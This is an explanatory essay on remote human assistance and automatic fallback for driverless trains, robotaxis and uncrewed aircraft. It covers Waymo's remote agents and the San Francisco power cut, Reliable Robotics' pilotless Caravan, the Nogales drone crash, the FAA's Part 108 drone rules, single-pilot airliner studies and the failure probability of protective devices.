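Trains had this head start of almost 40 years because a closed track removes most of what makes driving difficult. The rails steer the train, which leaves only speed and doors to control. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people and cars off the line. A single signalling system covers every train and keeps each one out of a section of track until the train in front has left it. The control system therefore only has to work out how far the train may go and how long it takes to stop, without recognising cyclists or predicting what pedestrians will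 do. Engineers could manage that with the electronics of the 1960s.

A closed track also makes stopping much safer. When a metro train breaks down, the signals hold back the train behind it, whereas no system holds back the traffic behind a stopped car. Passengers may have an unpleasant wait in a tunnel, but staff in the control centre can speak to them, and someone can walk to the train, unlock a panel and drive it by hand.

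Driverless trains can run on track that is not completely closed off if few people or vehicles enter it. The mining company Rio Tinto runs unattended iron-ore trains over long distances in Western Australia, on lines with level crossings. Few people live nearby, and controllers in Perth supervise the trains. A city street is at the other extreme, since anybody may enter it at any time.

### One request for remote assistance

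In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Their letters describe the job in unusual detail, although each company had an interest in making its vehicles sound independent. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compared its remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers and said that the assistants cannot drive the trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

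Motional's letter describes the process most clearly. If temporary barriers block a robotaxi's usual lane at a hotel entrance, for example, the car stops safely and sends a request to the company's centre in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a proposed plan.

An agent looks at the pictures from the car's outside cameras and sensors. Motional's agents cannot see or hear the passengers. The agent can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as making two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves, and stays where it is if, for example, a suitcase has rolled into its path since the agent answered. If the agent cannot solve the problem remotely, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

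Waymo's cars send requests more freely, and often while moving. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car may send one when more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. Software passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The simplest questions are whether a passenger has left the car or the seats are clean, and the most complex require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer arrives within seconds on average, and the agent returns to a shared pool to await a request from another car.

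The car keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers. In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a path, but the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to ride through. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, and the agent proposed that it merge again. If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over. Aurora's trucks are supposed to do the same on a freeway if nobody answers. Pulling over is usually safe, but in 2023 a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian while moving to the kerb.

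Under this arrangement, a person is in the loop only while a car waits for an answer. Waymo stresses that its agents do not watch the cars and are not expected to notice when one needs help. If a car misjudges a situation and sends no request, remote staff are unlikely to find out in time. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its staff do monitor the fleet, although they too give guidance only on request.

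Some of the remote staff's work has little to do with driving. Waymo's most senior agents, the Event Response Team, deal with collisions, talk to police and riders, and arrange towing. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keeps their phones out of reach.

### When remote staff move the car themselves

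Remote driving needs a faster link than remote assistance. If the video takes 300 milliseconds to reach the driver's screen, a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about four metres in that time, and it moves further before the driver's command reaches it.

Tesla's letter was the only one of the seven to describe remote driving as part of the service. As a last resort, its staff can take control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. At 10 miles an hour, the car covers only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla allows this because a remote driver can move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a technician to arrive.

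Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of its letter to Markey, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, excluding the agent's thinking time.

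| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Only at 2 mph, to clear a lane on a fast road | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad |
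| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

### Vehicles with no steering wheel

Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel, so someone can get in and drive if remote assistance fails. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. If one blocks a junction, a police officer cannot drive it away, so Zoox depends more heavily on the vehicle's ability to move itself, with or without remote guidance.

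American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, some of which assume a driver and so require mirrors and a brake pedal. A vehicle without this equipment needs an exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted one in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that Nuro had designed to carry no people. In August 2025, the agency gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its robotaxi on public roads.

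In a letter of March 2026, Zoox described the demonstration exemption it was still operating under as the first that NHTSA had issued to a domestic manufacturer. The exemption expressly allows remote guidance and requires Zoox to train its remote staff and report to the agency. Ordinary commercial service needs a different exemption, which federal law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. Zoox also needs permits from the states in which it operates, whichever federal exemption it holds.

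### How many cars one person can serve

The economic case for remote assistance depends on how many vehicles each person can look after. If a machine runs alone for a time *T* between requests, and each request takes a person a time *t*, then

machines per person = *T*/*t* + 1

While one machine runs alone for time *T*, the person can help *T*/*t* others, one after another, if each needs time *t*. Counting the first machine, one person can therefore handle *T*/*t* + 1 machines, a number that robot-control researchers call "fan-out". The time *t* must include working out what is going on, which may take longer than giving the answer.

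In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes a person one minute to answer. One person can serve at most 60 cars, so the fleet generates enough work for about 17 people. With only 17 on duty, most cars would have to wait, because requests come irregularly. With 25 on duty, each person is busy two-thirds of the time. If requests come at random, the chance that a car finds nobody free is then only about 4%, based on standard queueing theory.

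Suppose an event such as a snowstorm affects the whole fleet at once, and each car sends six requests an hour. The fleet then sends 6,000 requests an hour, but 25 people can answer only 1,500, so the backlog grows by 4,500 an hour. The company would need at least 100 people on duty to keep up.

If the cars stand still while they wait, the backlog cannot grow at this rate for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when 750 cars are waiting and the other 250 send a total of 1,500 requests an hour, the most the staff can answer. On average, each car then drives for ten minutes and waits for half an hour. About 70% of the cars are blocking the road half an hour after the storm starts, although a third of the staff's time was free before it.

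The formula works only if the machines have problems at different times, the same weakness that a bad batch of castings exposes in a machining cell.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis began to stop in the street. Fortune (2025) describes some that halted before a junction with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of it, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

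Three days later, Waymo published an account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars were built to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a request to confirm that they could go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting at junctions for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars.

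Waymo's January filing to the state commission adds times and numbers. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed down. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and someone had to fetch it after the rest.

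Several accounts mistake the 1,593 stops for the number of cars that stopped. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were at most 829, and they stopped about twice each on average. Waymo points out that the 1,593 include stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. That is reasonable, but it is still unknown how many cars were waiting for an agent. The company at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. A judge reprimanded it for this, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

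As in the imaginary fleet, the staff had enough spare time to absorb the extra requests for several hours, and then the backlog built up within an hour. But the numbers fit the example less well. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, who could clear 4,200 requests an hour if each answered one a minute. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request within two hours, that would have been only 3,500 an hour.

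Something else must have contributed to the backlog. Agents may have needed much longer than a minute to judge a dark, crowded junction where police were directing traffic. Cars may have sent several requests at the same junction, or only some of the agents may have had the right certificate. There may also have been fewer than 70 agents on duty that Saturday. The power cut confirms how a backlog forms, but Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell which of these explanations is right or how many staff would have prevented the backlog.

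Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noticed another problem in pictures from that evening. Some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may give permission to a car stuck behind another that is still waiting for an answer. To clear such a jam, somebody has to see the whole street and choose which car goes first.

The telephone line for emergency services also failed to cope. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff moved some cars themselves, and the head of the emergency department told a hearing in March that her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo knew of two cases in which city staff had moved its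 cars.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having no power, which gives the cars enough context to cross more junctions without requesting confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. In the formula, this increases *T*, which is cheaper than hiring people. It also removes a check that Waymo once considered worthwhile, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark junctions as well as the company believes.

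Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved its ability to bring in extra staff, but its representatives could not give a number, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who studies automation, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

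### What Waymo told the Senate

The power cut made remote staff a political subject. At a Senate hearing in early February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of them work in the Philippines. Waymo gave the details two weeks later in its letter to Markey and in a public post, *Advice, not control* (2026). The company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half, including the whole Event Response Team, were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two cities in the Philippines. The agents gave advice, which the car could reject, and did not drive the cars.

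In the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, objected that agents abroad need only a local driving licence, that the signal takes longer to reach them, and that foreign laws may apply to the data. Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, urged the Transportation Secretary in a 2026 letter to investigate remote staff based abroad. Tesla said that all of its own remote staff were in the United States.

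The complaint about delay is the weakest of these. Using an agent in the Philippines rather than Michigan adds a tenth of a second of delay, but a request takes seconds to answer in either place. Markey's staff argue that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. Waymo replies that the car brakes and swerves on its own in an emergency, and that its requests for help have nothing to do with avoiding an imminent collision.

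The concern about licences is harder to dismiss, because an agent who does not know an American road rule may give a wrong answer even over a fast connection. Waymo says it trains its agents abroad in local road rules, tests them for each type of request and retrains them every six months. It also cites a 2025 audit in which TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's guidelines. Error rates for the two groups of agents would help to show whether this is as good as an American licence, but Waymo has not released any.

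The most serious criticism concerns the assurance that a car will reject bad advice. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can reject a path through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But if it sends a request because its software cannot interpret what its sensors detect, it has much less to check the answer against, so the safeguard is likely to be weakest when the car most needs help.

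All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles had dropped from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

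Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get from remote agents. Seventy agents are on duty at any time, which adds up to about 11,800 hours a week, and the cars drive about four million miles in that week. If the agents were busy every minute, the cars would get an average of one minute of help for about every six miles. The true figure must be lower, since agents need spare time, but the number of agents doesn't show how much lower. It could be one minute in ten miles or one in a thousand, which would mean very different degrees of reliance on people.

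Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and his office announced a bill to set standards for their location, qualifications and delay. California had already passed a law that, from July 2026, requires companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds. But a faster answer does not ensure that anyone can move the car. On 4 July, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The mayor, who generally supports the industry, asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can handle large events before deploying them.

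Remote assistance also cannot help a car that does not recognise that it needs help. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called such repeated incursions an "imminent hazard". If the cars' software took the closed lanes for open road, nothing would have triggered a request for help, and the remote agents would have had no reason to look. The department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, but continues to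 test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

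## How aircraft fly with no pilot on board

A driverless car that cannot work out what to do can usually stop and wait for advice, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. To stop safely, it has to land, often on a runway many miles away. An aircraft with nobody on board therefore needs a person who can reach it by radio throughout the flight, or enough automation to finish the flight alone. Most designs include both, because radio links fail.

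### Flying by stick and flying by command

Some remote pilots fly by hand. The pilot of a Predator, an American military drone, sits at a console with a stick, a throttle and rudder pedals, watching video from a camera in the aircraft's nose. When the pilot moves the stick, a radio signal carries the movement to the aircraft.

This works badly over long distances. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth, and back down. The picture makes that trip to reach the pilot and the command makes it to reach the aircraft, so the total delay is about half a second plus processing time. A pilot who sees a wing drop just above the runway will correct it too late, and may then overcorrect. The US Air Force has dealt with this by having a crew near the runway fly the take-off and landing over a direct radio link, while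 a crew in the United States flies the rest.

In a supervised automated flight, a computer on board moves the controls and the remote pilot gives it commands, such as to change altitude or go round for another landing attempt. A half-second delay in a command reaching the aircraft hardly matters when the pilot is choosing a new altitude. The Global Hawk surveillance aircraft, whose ground station has no stick or pedals, flies this way.

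Nobody can intervene when a drone follows a stored route with its radio off, or once a supervised aircraft loses its link.

### An automated flight from taxi to landing

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company founded in 2017, automates the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine propeller aeroplane that carries freight to small airports. On 21 November 2023 it flew one, on loan from FedEx, with nobody on board. The flight from Hollister, California, lasted 12 minutes including taxiing. According to Transport Topics' *Pilotless FedEx, Reliable Robotics Plane Completes Flight*, the remote pilot was about 50 miles away in Mountain View and only monitored the aircraft and made the radio calls.

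The flight still needed people at the airport. The system could not start the engine, so somebody had to start it from inside the aeroplane. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that a team of ground observers supported the remote pilot and that four inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attended.

An aircraft with no pilot on board needs an accurate measurement of its position, especially for landing. In cruise, an error of 50 metres is harmless, but a runway at a small airport may be only 30 metres wide, and an aircraft whose height reading is two metres too low will start to level off too early. Airliners have made automatic landings since the 1960s by following radio beams from equipment beside the runway. Many small airports lack that equipment, so an aircraft that serves them has to locate the runway by other means,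 such as satellite navigation combined with its own motion sensors and a measurement of its height above the ground.

The Caravan's remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, used a menu of commands instead of conventional flight controls, according to *Reliable Robotics achieves uncrewed flight*, published by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). If another aircraft strayed onto the runway, for example, she could tell the Caravan to abandon the landing and fly another circuit, and the system would work out the turns and engine power. Tommalieh had helped design the interface, and the company had rehearsed hundreds of simulated flights with her in which it deliberately caused failures. She was therefore about as well prepared as a remote pilot of the system could be, and a pilot who learned it on a course might do less well.

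A pilot on board is also supposed to look out of the window for other aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft needs a "detect and avoid" system to do this. The system keeps the aircraft a comfortable distance from other traffic, and makes a sharper manoeuvre if that fails and a collision is close. Many aircraft broadcast their position or answer radio signals, but some old aeroplanes and gliders do neither, so Reliable Robotics adds a radar to detect them.

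The remote pilot can help avoid a collision only if the radar detects the other aircraft far enough away. When two aircraft fly head-on at 150 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by about 150 metres a second. If the radar detects the other aircraft at five kilometres, the remote pilot has about half a minute to choose a new course. At one kilometre, less than seven seconds remain, so the aircraft should turn by itself.

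Detection is harder near airports because aircraft there routinely fly close together. A warning distance that suits cruising flight would produce constant alarms in the circuit around a runway. Reliable Robotics tested its system in staged encounters at Hollister and reported that the FAA's collision-avoidance software changed its behaviour as intended between open airspace and the area around the airport. The company did not publish rates of missed or false alarms. The uncrewed flight in 2023 had observers on the ground, so it did not test how well the aircraft could avoid traffic alone.

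The remaining task is to talk to air traffic control. Controllers give most instructions by voice, and other pilots listen to the same frequency to learn what is happening around them. When Tommalieh pressed a button to talk, a satellite link carried her voice to the Caravan, and the Caravan's radio broadcast it, so she would have sounded to the controller like a pilot on board. If the controller tells the aircraft to turn, the remote pilot has to understand the instruction, repeat it and enter it as a command. The radio calls were her only active job that day, but any change a controller requested would have had to go through her.

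### When the radio link fails

Because so much depends on the link, Reliable Robotics uses several. Oxford (2026), in *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*, describes connections through two satellite networks, one in low orbit and one geostationary, plus ground stations around busy airports. If each of two links is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or one hour in 10,000. But a power failure on the aircraft would cut off both.

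A lost-link procedure is the plan an aircraft follows when it loses its control link. It usually begins when the aircraft has received no valid signal for a set period. The aircraft changes the code it transmits to air traffic control radar. In the United States, the new code alerts controllers that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its link. The aircraft then flies a stored route, perhaps climbing first to improve reception, and circles at a chosen point while it tries to reconnect. If it still has no link after a certain time, it lands at a preselected airport or, if it cannot land by itself, comes down in an area its operators picked because few people live there.

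If the timer is too short, the aircraft abandons its route every time the signal drops briefly, but if it is too long, the aircraft may keep flying towards traffic that a controller has just told it to avoid. The stored route also has to stay up to date, since a route that was safe at take-off may lead into a thunderstorm three hours later.

Air traffic controllers need to know in advance what route an uncrewed aircraft will follow if it loses its control link. When a crewed aircraft's radio fails, its pilot can still see the weather and other traffic and has rules to follow. When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, controllers can only clear other traffic from its stored route, which works as long as the aircraft can fly that route.

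### The Nogales crash

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection had been using the aircraft to patrol the Mexican border. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash much as it would that of a crewed aircraft.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. The pilot's console froze, as it had before, so the pilot transferred control of the aircraft to the other console. Each console had a lever that adjusted the picture when the console controlled the camera but could shut off the engine's fuel when the console controlled the aircraft. The checklist included matching the positions of the two levers before transferring control. The pilot did not do this, so the transfer cut off the fuel.

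The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not realise why. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, climb and fly a stored route. Without engine power, it could not climb, and it sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna. To save its battery, it had already turned off some electrical equipment, including the device that made it easy to see on radar. Nobody was hurt.

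The board blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. It also criticised the unresolved console failures and the agency's poor oversight. A pilot on board might have made the same mistake with a badly designed lever, but would have heard the engine stop. The lost-link procedure was reasonable for a working aircraft that had lost its signal, but the pilot used it on one whose engine had stopped. This cut the link he might have used to find the fault.

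### Landing by hand and landing automatically

A menu of commands removes some of these opportunities for error and should help most during landing. The US Army's Hunter drone had an "external pilot", who stood near the runway and landed it with a hand-held controller, much like a model aeroplane. When the drone flew towards the pilot, its right wing was on the pilot's left, so the pilot had to reverse the usual stick movements. In a 2004 review of military drone accidents, FAA researcher Kevin Williams found that landing was a particular problem for external pilots.

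The Army's Shadow drone landed automatically, and human error contributed to a smaller share of its accidents. This fits the case for automatic landing but does not prove it, because more frequent engine failures would also reduce that share, even if crews made just as many mistakes. A fair comparison would count accidents per thousand landings for the same type of aircraft, landed both automatically and manually in similar weather.

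### One pilot for each aircraft

Reliable Robotics plans to have each remote pilot supervise one aircraft at a time, which rules out the kind of backlog that built up at Waymo in San Francisco. Airlines would save because pilots would spend less time waiting between flights. A pilot who flies parcels to a small town in the morning may spend the day there before flying back, whereas a remote pilot could guide an early flight on the East Coast and then switch to one on the West Coast.

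In 2023 Robert Rose, the chief executive of Reliable Robotics, expected FAA approval within two years. By spring 2026 the FAA had accepted the company's plans for proving the system safe, but the company was still delivering the evidence. Delays like this are common in aviation and do not show that anything is wrong with the system.

In March 2026 the FAA chose Reliable Robotics and the City of Albuquerque for one of eight projects in a trial programme for new kinds of aircraft. Their flights were due to start in August, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026). On 31 August the FAA (2026) announced the programme's first test flight of a remotely piloted aircraft, but this was a cargo aircraft from another company, Elroy, in Louisiana. Reliable's Caravan flew at Albuquerque in October, so the project's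 flights seem to have started about two months late. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, notes that the Albuquerque airport handles both civilian and military traffic, which makes it a harder setting than Hollister.

AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* notes that the FAA did not say whether the Caravan carried a safety pilot or how long the flight lasted. The planned service would carry cargo from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

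Joby Aviation, better known for its electric air taxi, was more open about who was on board when it completed a 3,199-mile trip across the United States in another automated Caravan in September 2026. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a safety pilot sat in the cockpit but made no control inputs. Over a month of separate flights, the aircraft diverted around severe weather and used some airports that were new to it. *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* (Case) reports that a pilot on the ground, at times more than 2,300 miles away, remained in charge, spoke to air traffic controllers and could change the flight plan.

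A flight in which the safety pilot never touches the controls is good evidence that the automation can handle ordinary conditions, but weak evidence that it can handle rare emergencies. Joby claims more than 800 hours of automated flight. Even if there were no accidents in those hours, the true accident rate could be as high as one in about 270 hours, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of hours. Small private aircraft in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours.

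### Part 108 and the drone that nobody may steer

In the United States, the operator of a small commercial drone must normally keep it in sight or get individual permission to fly it farther. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, that would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine for deliveries, inspections and similar work.

The FAA's proposal would replace the pilot with a "flight coordinator", who watches one or more drones and can give simple commands, such as to hold position, return or land, but does not fly by hand. An organisation would hold the permission to fly and most of the legal responsibility. The FAA reasons that the automation should do the flying and that a manual mode would bring back the errors people can make when steering by hand, particularly over a delayed link. Because coordinators cannot steer, they also do not need a pilot's skills, so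 a company could train them more quickly.

Operators who inspect structures or search for missing people object that they sometimes need to fly by hand. Someone who spots a crack in a pylon may want to move the drone half a metre to the left and look again, and no menu of commands can include every such movement. The objection is strong when the drone has a good link and hovers near a structure, where a person can see the result of each movement, but much weaker for a delivery drone ten miles away. A rule could accommodate both cases by letting the coordinator nudge the drone while software prevents it from hitting anything, although the FAA would then have to decide how much nudging counts as flying by hand.

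Pilots of crewed aircraft complain instead about who must give way. Under the proposed Part 108, drones would have priority unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, taking off or landing, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). More than half of the original comments concerned this part of the proposal, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

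A pilot has to see a drone to give way to it. From a kilometre away, a drone one metre wide looks as small as a one-millimetre dot seen from one metre, and a helicopter at 100 knots covers that kilometre in about 20 seconds. A helicopter pilot who does not broadcast a position would therefore find it difficult to meet the duty to give way. The proposal makes more sense as pressure on pilots to fit a broadcasting device, since the drone then has to give way to them.

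The final rule missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by a presidential order. A government shutdown delayed it, and in January the FAA reopened comments on position broadcasts and priority. A transportation official later said that the final version would closely match what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The rule went to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still there on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress.

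### Leaving one pilot alone in an airliner

Airlines have a different plan for saving pilots' time. Large airliners carry at least two pilots. Under "extended minimum crew operations", one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Under single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be in the cockpit throughout the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

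The researchers reviewed earlier work and existing single-pilot flying, and surveyed airline crews. They concluded in 2025 that flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two, at least in present cockpits. The hazards they named were incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking from a rest, the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes, and the lone pilot's need to go to the toilet. The conclusion leaves open how much more dangerous such flights would be, but in aviation the people who want to remove a safeguard have to show that the flight is as safe without it.

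Pilot incapacitation is the easiest hazard to quantify. *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the part of the study on single-pilot operations, cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of incapacitation, and in every case the other pilot landed safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because accident data may omit cases where a lone pilot fainted briefly and recovered.

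Medical incapacitation occurs less than once per million flight hours, but milder problems are far more common. In the survey, crew members noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is once or twice a year for a pilot who flies 800 hours a year. The figure is rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include severe tiredness. It also excludes cases that other crew members missed.

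Medical examiners use a calculation called the 1% rule to decide who is fit to fly, and it shows how much the second pilot contributes. Suppose a pilot has a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about one chance in a million per hour. The usual version of the rule assumes that only a tenth of the flight, near take-off and landing, is critical, and that the second pilot fails to save the aircraft in one of every 100 critical cases:

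chance of a fatal accident per hour = 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

With only one pilot, incapacitation at any point in the flight leads to a crash unless something else lands the aircraft. The chance of such a crash rises from one in a billion per hour to one in a million. To offset that thousandfold increase, an automatic system would have to detect the incapacitation and land safely in 999 out of 1,000 cases.

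Detecting that a pilot is incapacitated may be harder than landing the aircraft automatically. Rutten and colleagues judge that cameras and body-worn sensors do not yet detect incapacitation well enough, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. A system could instead monitor for expected control inputs or require the pilot to press a button regularly, as on some trains. But a confused pilot may still press the button, and the system would have to detect a problem almost at once when the aircraft is close to the ground.

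Small aircraft, including some business jets such as the HondaJet, already fly with one pilot. European regulators allow this only if the aircraft has certain equipment, which for the HondaJet includes a working autopilot. Rutten and colleagues say regulators accept the risk partly because few people are on board, whereas an airliner can carry 10 to 100 times as many.

An airline can't simply go from two pilots to one and later to none by adding a little automation each time, because an airliner with one pilot still depends on a person. Its autopilot can disconnect when its sensors disagree, and the designers assume that someone in the cockpit will then take over. With the second pilot removed, the airliner still needs that person but has nobody on board to cover for them.

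An aircraft designed to fly with no pilot on board must deal with smoke, tripped circuit breakers and autopilot failures by itself or with help over a radio link that may also fail. The design also removes the risk of a pilot falling ill on board, and a remote pilot who faints in a control room has colleagues nearby. An airliner that could reliably land itself whenever its only pilot collapsed would already have much of the automation that an aircraft with no pilot needs.

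## Automatic protection when no operator can act

A driver who feels a tyre burst grips the wheel and brakes gently, and a pilot who smells smoke looks for the nearest runway. A machine with no operator must be designed to respond to such emergencies itself. It has to detect that something is wrong and carry out a fallback action that ends in a safe state. The difficulty depends mostly on how far the machine is from a safe state.

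### Stopping a lathe, a car and an aircraft

Stopping a lathe by cutting power to its motors removes most of the danger within a second or two, which is why jidoka suits factories so well. But even in a factory, someone has to consider the effects of a stop. A robot that holds a casting with an electromagnet, for example, will drop it when the power fails, unless the magnet has a backup supply.

An automated car that has to stop can stay in its lane or pull over. If it stays in its lane, another car may hit it from behind. If it pulls over, its steering, brakes and sensors have to work for several more seconds, and its software must correctly identify what is beside and underneath the car.

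An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so a fallback such as following a stored route after losing its radio link may last half an hour or more.

A longer fallback is riskier because something else has more time to break. Suppose the equipment the fallback needs fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance of a failure is one in 18 million during a two-second stop and one in 20,000 during a half-hour diversion. This is one reason aircraft carry duplicate instruments, computers and power supplies that a lathe doesn't need.

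Where stopping is safe, engineers can also design a system so that a fault stops it. On many trains, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. Engineers call this design fail-safe. It doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, because no control position is safe to leave in place when neither a pilot nor an autopilot is flying.

### The chance that a protective device fails

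Many protective devices do nothing for years, so a fault in one can go unnoticed. If a pressure switch that should shut down a boiler breaks in March, the boiler runs as usual until the pressure rises too high, perhaps in November, and the switch fails to shut it down. Regular tests find such faults earlier.

Let λ be the rate at which a device develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, and *T* the time between tests. As long as λ*T* is small, the chance that the device breaks between two tests is about λ*T*. On average it breaks halfway through, so it then stays broken for half the interval. Multiplying the two gives

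average probability of failure on demand = λ*T*/2

where a "demand" is an occasion on which the device has to act. If λ is 0.000001 per hour, or about one fault in 114 years, and staff test the device once a year (every 8,760 hours), the answer is about 0.0044, or one failure in 230 demands. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.0004. If the boiler overheats once in ten years, the yearly-tested switch would let it do so unchecked about once in 2,300 years.

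The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff repair each one immediately. A technician who presses a test button may check the electronics but not the valve that has to close. *T* for that valve is then its whole working life, and after 20 years without a full test, its average probability of failure is nearly 9%. The formula also leaves out design errors. A device can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a situation its designers did not consider.

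### Why a second device may add little

If two of the yearly-tested switches failed independently, both would fail in about one demand in 52,000. (If staff test both on the same day, the figure is nearer one in 39,000, since both are most likely to be broken late in the year.)

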